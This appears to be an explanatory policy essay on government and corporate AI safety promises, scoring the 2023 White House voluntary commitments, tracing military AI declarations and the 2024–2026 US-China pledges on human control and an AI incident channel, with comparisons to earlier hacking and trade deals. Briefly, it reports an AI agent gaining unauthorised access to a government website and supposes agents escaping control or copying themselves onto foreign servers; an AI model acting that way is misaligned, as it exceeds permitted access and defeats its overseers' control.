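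China has relied on guidance for the most severe risks. In September 2024 a national standards committee published a non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, and an updated version a year later put more emphasis on the danger that people could lose control of AI. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments through an industry association, including promises to look for weaknesses in their models and be open about how they reduce risks. These resemble Western companies' promises, and in both cases no official body reports on whether the companies keep them.

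China also shelved an AI law. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft, but the 2025 plan dropped it. Instead, the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law that October, adding an article that commits the state to support AI research, improve ethical rules and strengthen safety supervision, but places no specific duties on developers. Britain did much the same a year later, moving from a promised AI law to a clause in a cyber security bill. The two countries have very different political systems, but both governments may have held back because they want more AI and fear that a general law would slow it down.

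### What companies did with their promises to the White House

Governments have often asked companies to make the promises instead. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), protect their model weights from theft, label AI-generated images and sound, and report what their models could do. These commitments remained in place after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

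Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 items taken word for word from the text, and gave a company one point for each item it had met according to its own public documents published up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-item pairs, then the whole team settled disagreements.

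The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI had the highest, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple had the lowest, with four.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| Non-members | 10 | 40.7% |

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, all signed in July 2023, so the two comparisons in the table largely overlap. The only other company to sign that month, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average. Signing early therefore doesn't seem to go with a better score unless the company is also a leading developer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. Von Stein found the same pattern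 in treaties, which countries tended to sign when they were ready to comply.

Scores also varied widely between commitments. Labelling AI-generated content averaged 92.2%, but half of the companies made no models that produce images or sound, and most of these got full marks without doing anything. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws averaged 34.4%. Protecting model weights had the lowest average, with 11 companies scoring zero. Wang and colleagues give that average as both 17% and 22.9%. The lower figure must be right, because three companies scored 66.7% and the other two with any score can have met only one of the three items, which makes the average about 17%.

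The average of 53.3% is not a rate of compliance, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments, and a company might guard its model weights well but sensibly not disclose how. Other scores are probably too generous, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its services makes abuse harder to detect.

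The wording of the commitments caused some of the trouble. Two scorers who had both studied the text closely initially disagreed on 117 of 480 judgements, so a company could easily have read its promises differently from the White House. Wang and colleagues call the 75.6% agreement substantial, but two people tossing coins would agree half the time.

The study provides little evidence on whether governments keep their own promises. It also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because it has no scores from before 2023 or for companies that never signed. It does show that a government announced a set of promises without assigning anyone to check them, leaving four university researchers to reconstruct the results from company websites. Only one item, sharing information with the government, depended much on the government doing its part. Of the 16 companies, only OpenAI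 and Anthropic got that point, because they had signed agreements giving the American institute access to their models. The government got more from those two companies by founding an institute than it got from the other 14 by collecting signatures.

### Military AI

Governments have made their pledges on military AI almost entirely through non-binding declarations. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which 58 countries, but not China or Russia, had endorsed by late 2024. The endorsing countries pledged to carry out legal reviews of military AI, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

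In its February 2023 declaration on military AI, the United States mostly promised to continue its existing policy. The Pentagon had updated its directive on autonomous weapons three weeks earlier, with similar requirements for testing and human judgement. This made the promise credible, but it gave rivals almost no new information about American plans. The first version of the declaration also said that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other countries endorsed from November 2023 left this out.

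A second series of promises comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The counts for 2023 and 2024 are from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research institute. The 2026 count is from the list in the *A Coruña Declaration* from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| Summit | Document | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
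|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | Over 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Over 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

Only about a third of the countries at the 2026 summit signed the joint declaration on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). By late February 40 out of 85 had signed, and Spain's list has since reached 45, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Ukraine and Pakistan. Even with the late signatures, support was lower than in 2024.

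The civilian summits gained signatures as their promises became vaguer, but REAIM lost signatures even though its 2026 document fell short of what an independent commission had recommended. The commission wanted a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, a permanent forum for talks and a network of experts, but the final text included none of these. The 2024 document had called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. RSIS considers the omission unsurprising, since every nuclear-armed state voted against a 2025 United Nations resolution about AI and nuclear weapons or abstained.

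Vague wording was evidently not enough to attract signatures in 2026. Delegates told Reuters (in a report carried by Dawn) that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitate to sign. A missing signature may therefore reflect a country's diplomatic worries that week more than its plans for autonomous weapons. RSIS still treats the list of signatories as a measure of support for limits on military AI, and argues that the middle powers that founded REAIM could keep it going without the superpowers. They could, but the promises would then cover few of the armed forces with the most advanced military AI.

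The American record is the most informative part of the table, because the Biden administration endorsed the 2023 and 2024 REAIM documents and the Trump administration declined the third. Neither needed approval from Congress, since a president can support or reject a declaration alone, as with an executive order. China's refusals are more consistent, and they began with the document that mentioned human control of nuclear weapons. But President Xi affirmed that principle when he met President Biden in November 2024, so China's absence from the REAIM list didn't mean that it rejected the idea.

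## What have the United States and China promised each other on AI?

Since 2024 the United States and China have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to the American government, they also promised to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Their presidents made these promises at summits, and none has become a treaty.

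| Summit | Undertaking | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 (Biden and Xi) | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments |
| Beijing, May 2026 (Trump and Xi) | Hold talks on AI between the governments | China first |
| Washington, September 2026 (Trump and Xi) | An AI dialogue, with another exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments |
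| Shenzhen, November 2026 (Trump and Xi) | Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | The American treasury secretary |

### Lima and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, as Biden and Xi had agreed the previous November. They issued no joint statement and didn't hold a second round before Biden left office.

When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This revealed more about China's position than about the American one. The Pentagon had already adopted the policy in its 2022 review of American nuclear forces, whereas China had declined two months before the meeting to endorse a summit document containing the same principle.

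Affirming a need is weaker than promising to act, and the leaders didn't define "human control". Suppose an AI system analyses radar data and tells a president that missiles will land in ten minutes. The president would still make the decision, but with little evidence except the system's warning. Either government could rely on such a system and still claim that a human was in control.

Trump took office two months after the Lima meeting, and AI came up again at the Beijing summit of 13–15 May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry announced on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI. The US government did not at first issue a similar statement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet dated 17 May, began with the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability", which both governments have used since.

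In July, Reuters reported that the United States and China were planning AI talks for September (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026), and Quartz (2026) added that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. Bessent discussed AI with China's vice-premier He Lifeng on 20 September, during the eighth round of the countries' trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue within the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

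The governments therefore kept the May promise in about four months, although only one of them had announced it at the time. This is a reason not to dismiss a promise just because only one side has announced it. However, a promise to hold a meeting is among the easiest to keep.

### The September texts

After the Washington summit, each government published its own version of what the leaders had agreed on AI. The table shows both versions, using the wording in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

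| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | "established" | "agree on the establishment" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "agreed to establish" one for SI incidents | "agree to establish" one for AI incidents |

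The two versions match so closely that officials must have negotiated the text together. Both refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments seem to count the September session between Bessent and He as the first. The difference between "by" and "in" is minor. A meeting in October would have satisfied only the American version, and a meeting in December would have satisfied neither.

The difference in terms could matter more. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, but researchers have long used the term for systems far more capable than any human. A later American administration could argue that an accident with an ordinary AI agent wasn't an "SI incident" and that it didn't have to report it. That argument is unlikely while the officials who negotiated the text are in office.

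Neither version defines an incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website, ChinaTechNews reported. Neither text settles whether Washington should have told Beijing about such a case, which involved an American company and a third country. A few days before the summit, Bessent said he hoped the two sides would begin to discuss protocols for the main dangers, including AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups, the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. So in September the governments had agreed to build a channel but had not agreed what to use it for.

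AI was one of many subjects at the summit. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts it seventh on the official Chinese list, between cooperation against drug trafficking and the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible" but set no date.

The same governments were more precise about trade. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, China agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028. Anyone with the customs figures will be able to check that promise. The AI promises have no quantities, and only the November exchange has a date.

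### Shenzhen

Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", ChinaTechNews reported. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips. Trump and Xi met three days later. The next day Bessent said on television that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

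China's account doesn't confirm this. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presented this as Xi's own proposal and didn't mention military decisions. It did use the word "agreed" for a plan to develop the relationship of "strategic stability", so Chinese officials could have recorded an agreement on military AI in the same way if they had wanted to.

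Their account doesn't contradict Bessent either. Governments choose what to include in such summaries, and Xinhua's included Trump's statement that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". Xi's proposal also covers all AI, which would include military AI. Most likely, both leaders spoke in favour of human control in general terms, and Bessent described this as an agreement about military decisions. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons covers much less but is better established, because both governments put it in writing.

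Bessent gave a narrow and a wide version of the promise. The narrow one covers launching major military operations and would change very little, because it is hard to imagine either government planning to let a computer start a war. The wide one covers any military decision and would restrict some weapons that American policy allows, so the two governments would have had to work out which systems it covered. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

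The governments had also promised another exchange in the AI dialogue that month. In September, Bessent had named Shenzhen as the venue, and he travelled there with Trump. Xinhua's account of the presidents' meeting doesn't mention a session of the dialogue, but officials could have met separately. Either government could also count the presidents' remarks about AI as an exchange. An outsider should treat this promise as unresolved until one of the governments says who met and when.

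There is little sign that the incident channel is working. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November, almost eight weeks after the Washington summit, that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By comparison, the 1963 agreement that set up the hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union had an annex specifying the cable route and the equipment each side would supply, and the line was working ten weeks after the two governments signed it.

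### The 2015 promise on hacking

The two countries have made earlier promises whose results outsiders could measure. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to benefit its companies. They also agreed to set up a hotline and hold regular meetings of senior officials, the first by the end of that year.

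Officials held that first meeting in early December 2015 and two more in 2016. The Trump administration replaced these meetings with a different dialogue soon after the president who had promised them left office.

The promise to stop stealing secrets is harder to judge. The American security company FireEye studied 262 break-ins by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China. It found that the number of networks these groups were active in each month fell from about 60 in early 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016, but that the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. It also found 13 groups still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. The day after the leaders' announcement, another security company, CrowdStrike, detected an attempted break-in by hackers it linked to the Chinese government.

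There are at least four explanations for the fall.

- **American pressure.** In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and in August 2015 newspapers reported that Obama was preparing sanctions. A senior Chinese official flew to Washington in September to negotiate before Xi's visit. This explanation fits the timing best.
- **Changes inside China.** Xi was reorganising the armed forces and punishing corruption, which probably stopped some military hackers from stealing secrets for private clients.
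- **Better concealment.** FireEye could count only the break-ins it noticed, so more careful hackers would have looked like fewer hackers.
- **The agreement itself.** It may have strengthened a trend that was already under way, or simply recorded it.

The theft then increased again. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, although he accepted that attacks had dropped dramatically after it. The next month the Justice Department charged two more hackers, alleging that they worked with China's civilian intelligence service. This fits the second explanation, because the work had moved from the armed forces to a more careful organisation. The renewed theft also fits the first, because by 2018 the United States had already imposed tariffs on China, so Beijing had less to lose by offending it.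 The agreement probably had some effect for a year or two, but we can't tell how much from FireEye's figures.

The wording also made breaches hard to prove. The agreement prohibited spying only when the aim was to help companies, and allowed it for military purposes. If hackers stole jet engine designs, an investigator would have to know who received them. A promise about "major military operations" would create a similar problem, because a government could call almost any strike minor.

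### The 2020 promise to buy American goods

In January 2020 the two governments signed the Phase One trade agreement. China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have bought at the 2017 rate, for a total of $502 billion. The economist Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute tracked the purchases monthly and found that China had bought about $289 billion by the end of 2021, 57% of the target. Two years at the 2017 rate would have come to $302 billion, so China bought none of the extra $200 billion.

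| Category | Extra purchases promised ($ billion) | Share of the full target met |
|---|---|---|
| Farm products | 32.0 | 83% |
| Manufactured goods | 77.7 | 59% |
| Services | 37.9 | 52% |
| Energy | 52.4 | 37% |

The pandemic is a good excuse for the shortfall in services, because Chinese tourists and students could no longer travel to the United States. It explains much less of the shortfall in goods. China's total imports of goods were worth about 46% more in 2021 than in 2017, so Chinese buyers were spending more abroad, but not on the American products in the agreement.

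The targets were also unrealistic. China was supposed to buy two-thirds more than at the 2017 rate, while both countries kept most of the tariffs from their trade war. Aircraft made up a large part of the manufactured goods, but Boeing's best-selling aircraft had been grounded in China since March 2019. Energy purchases rose, but the target was several times the 2017 level. Even a government that wanted to keep its word would have missed some of these targets, for reasons that a government that didn't care could also use as excuses.

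The state's control over buyers probably helps to explain why farm products did best, as it helps to explain the results of China's industrial plans. State-owned companies buy much of China's imported grain and can follow orders, but the government can't order families to choose American cars.

China did better on the parts of the agreement that called for specific official actions. In October 2020 the American government reported that China had carried out at least 50 of 57 technical commitments on farm trade, such as approving more American meat plants for export. The administration that made this count had negotiated the agreement and faced an election within weeks, but American exporters would have noticed if the barriers had remained.

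Outsiders could see the shortfall early. By the end of 2020, China had bought about 58% of the goods it had promised to buy that year, almost the same share as the final result. The agreement allowed the United States to retaliate, but neither Trump nor Biden did so over the missing purchases before the two years ended. The US trade representative opened an investigation in October 2025, almost four years after the deadline.

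### Five tests for each promise

The table shows whether each promise has a specific action, a date, a responsible office, a consequence for breaking it, and a way for outsiders to check that it is kept.

| Promise | Defined act | Date | Responsible office | Cost of breaking it | How outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | Partly | None | None named | Very low | They can't |
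| Hold AI talks (May 2026) | Yes | None | None named at first | Low | Official announcements |
| Next exchange (September 2026) | Yes | November 2026 | US Treasury, He Lifeng's team | Low | Official announcements |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Partly | None | None named | Low until an accident | Staffing, if published |
| Humans in military AI decisions (November 2026) | No | None | None named | Very low | They can't |
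| No commercial hacking (2015) | Yes, but depends on intent | Immediate | Senior ministers | Possible sanctions | Security companies, in part |
| Phase One purchases (2020) | Yes, in dollars | End of 2021 | Trade officials | Possible tariffs | Monthly trade figures |

The purchase promise did best in this table, yet China missed the target by more than $200 billion. Passing the tests makes a promise easier to check, but not more likely to succeed. In the hacking case, officials couldn't always prove a breach, but the threat of sanctions was recent and believable, and the attacks fell for a time. If any column helps with a forecast, it is probably the penalty for breaking the promise, provided the other government is willing to impose it. None of the AI promises carries a penalty.

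A particular weakness of the AI promises is who is responsible for them. Bessent and He are their countries' chief trade negotiators, and neither runs an organisation that tests AI models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that in both countries the people who know how to test advanced models are often not the ones with the power to make decisions. The United States has at least nine agencies with some role in frontier AI, but none is clearly in charge of testing models, deciding on their release or negotiating with China about their risks.

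This could cause trouble even if both governments are sincere. Suppose engineers at an American company find that one of their models has copied itself onto servers in China. They might tell the Commerce Department's testing centre, which has the technical staff, but the Treasury has the relationship with Beijing. Unless the agencies have agreed in advance who alerts Beijing, the warning could arrive days late.

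### Hopeful and sceptical readings

One reason for hope is that the two governments went from no official AI talks under Trump to a first meeting, a shared text and a promised channel in about four months. In September, China's government called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026), and Bessent called that month's talks "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to prolong stability between the two countries. After the Beijing summit, Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai also described long-term prospects for AI cooperation as promising.

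A stronger argument for optimism is that the two governments want some of the same things. Neither gains from a runaway AI agent that attacks banks in both countries, or from a terrorist who uses a Chinese model to make a weapon. Even nonbinding statements about accidents can therefore be informative. Holding the dialogue within the trade talks also helps, because trade officials have been meeting regularly and have other reasons to continue.

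Sceptics can point out that the talks haven't changed either government's policy on AI. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He had earlier dismissed fears that AI could threaten human survival as a "sick conspiracy", while Chinese state media accused American AI leaders of spreading fear. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Before the September summit, Chinese commentators had predicted that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI, according to Asia Times (2026). Washington did so with the November chip restrictions.

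These facts are weaker evidence against the talks than they seem. Rivals have the greatest need for a way to warn each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline less than a year after nearly going to war over Cuba, while they were still building nuclear weapons. The chip restrictions would count against the dialogue only if China responded by refusing to take part, but Xi was still calling for coordination on AI three days after the Commerce Department announced them.

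A better reason for scepticism is that China has withheld dialogue during disputes. In August 2022 it suspended military and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If an AI accident happened during a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs, Chinese officials might again refuse to talk. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think that chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington will test the relationship, which has depended heavily on the warmth between Trump and Xi. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two leaders holding hands and briefly hugging at a summit that left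 the disputes over chips unresolved.

For the channel to help in a crisis, several things have to go right. With invented numbers, suppose there is an 80% chance that it exists and has trained staff when an accident happens, a 40% chance that the country responsible reports the accident in time, and a 70% chance that the other country answers and believes the report. The chance that all three happen is

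0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 22%.

If the two governments agreed in detail on what they must report, and this raised the middle figure to 90%, the chance would rise to 50%. Agreeing on a definition of a serious incident would therefore help the channel much more than another statement of support. Such an agreement would also be awkward, because a government that reports an accident admits that one of its companies lost control of a model, and its rival could use the admission in negotiations or in public.

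Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If either government publishes a definition of an incident or names the office that will receive alerts, outsiders should be more confident that the channel will work. Another joint statement that AI must stay under human control should hardly affect their confidence, because the governments could make it without intending to act on it.
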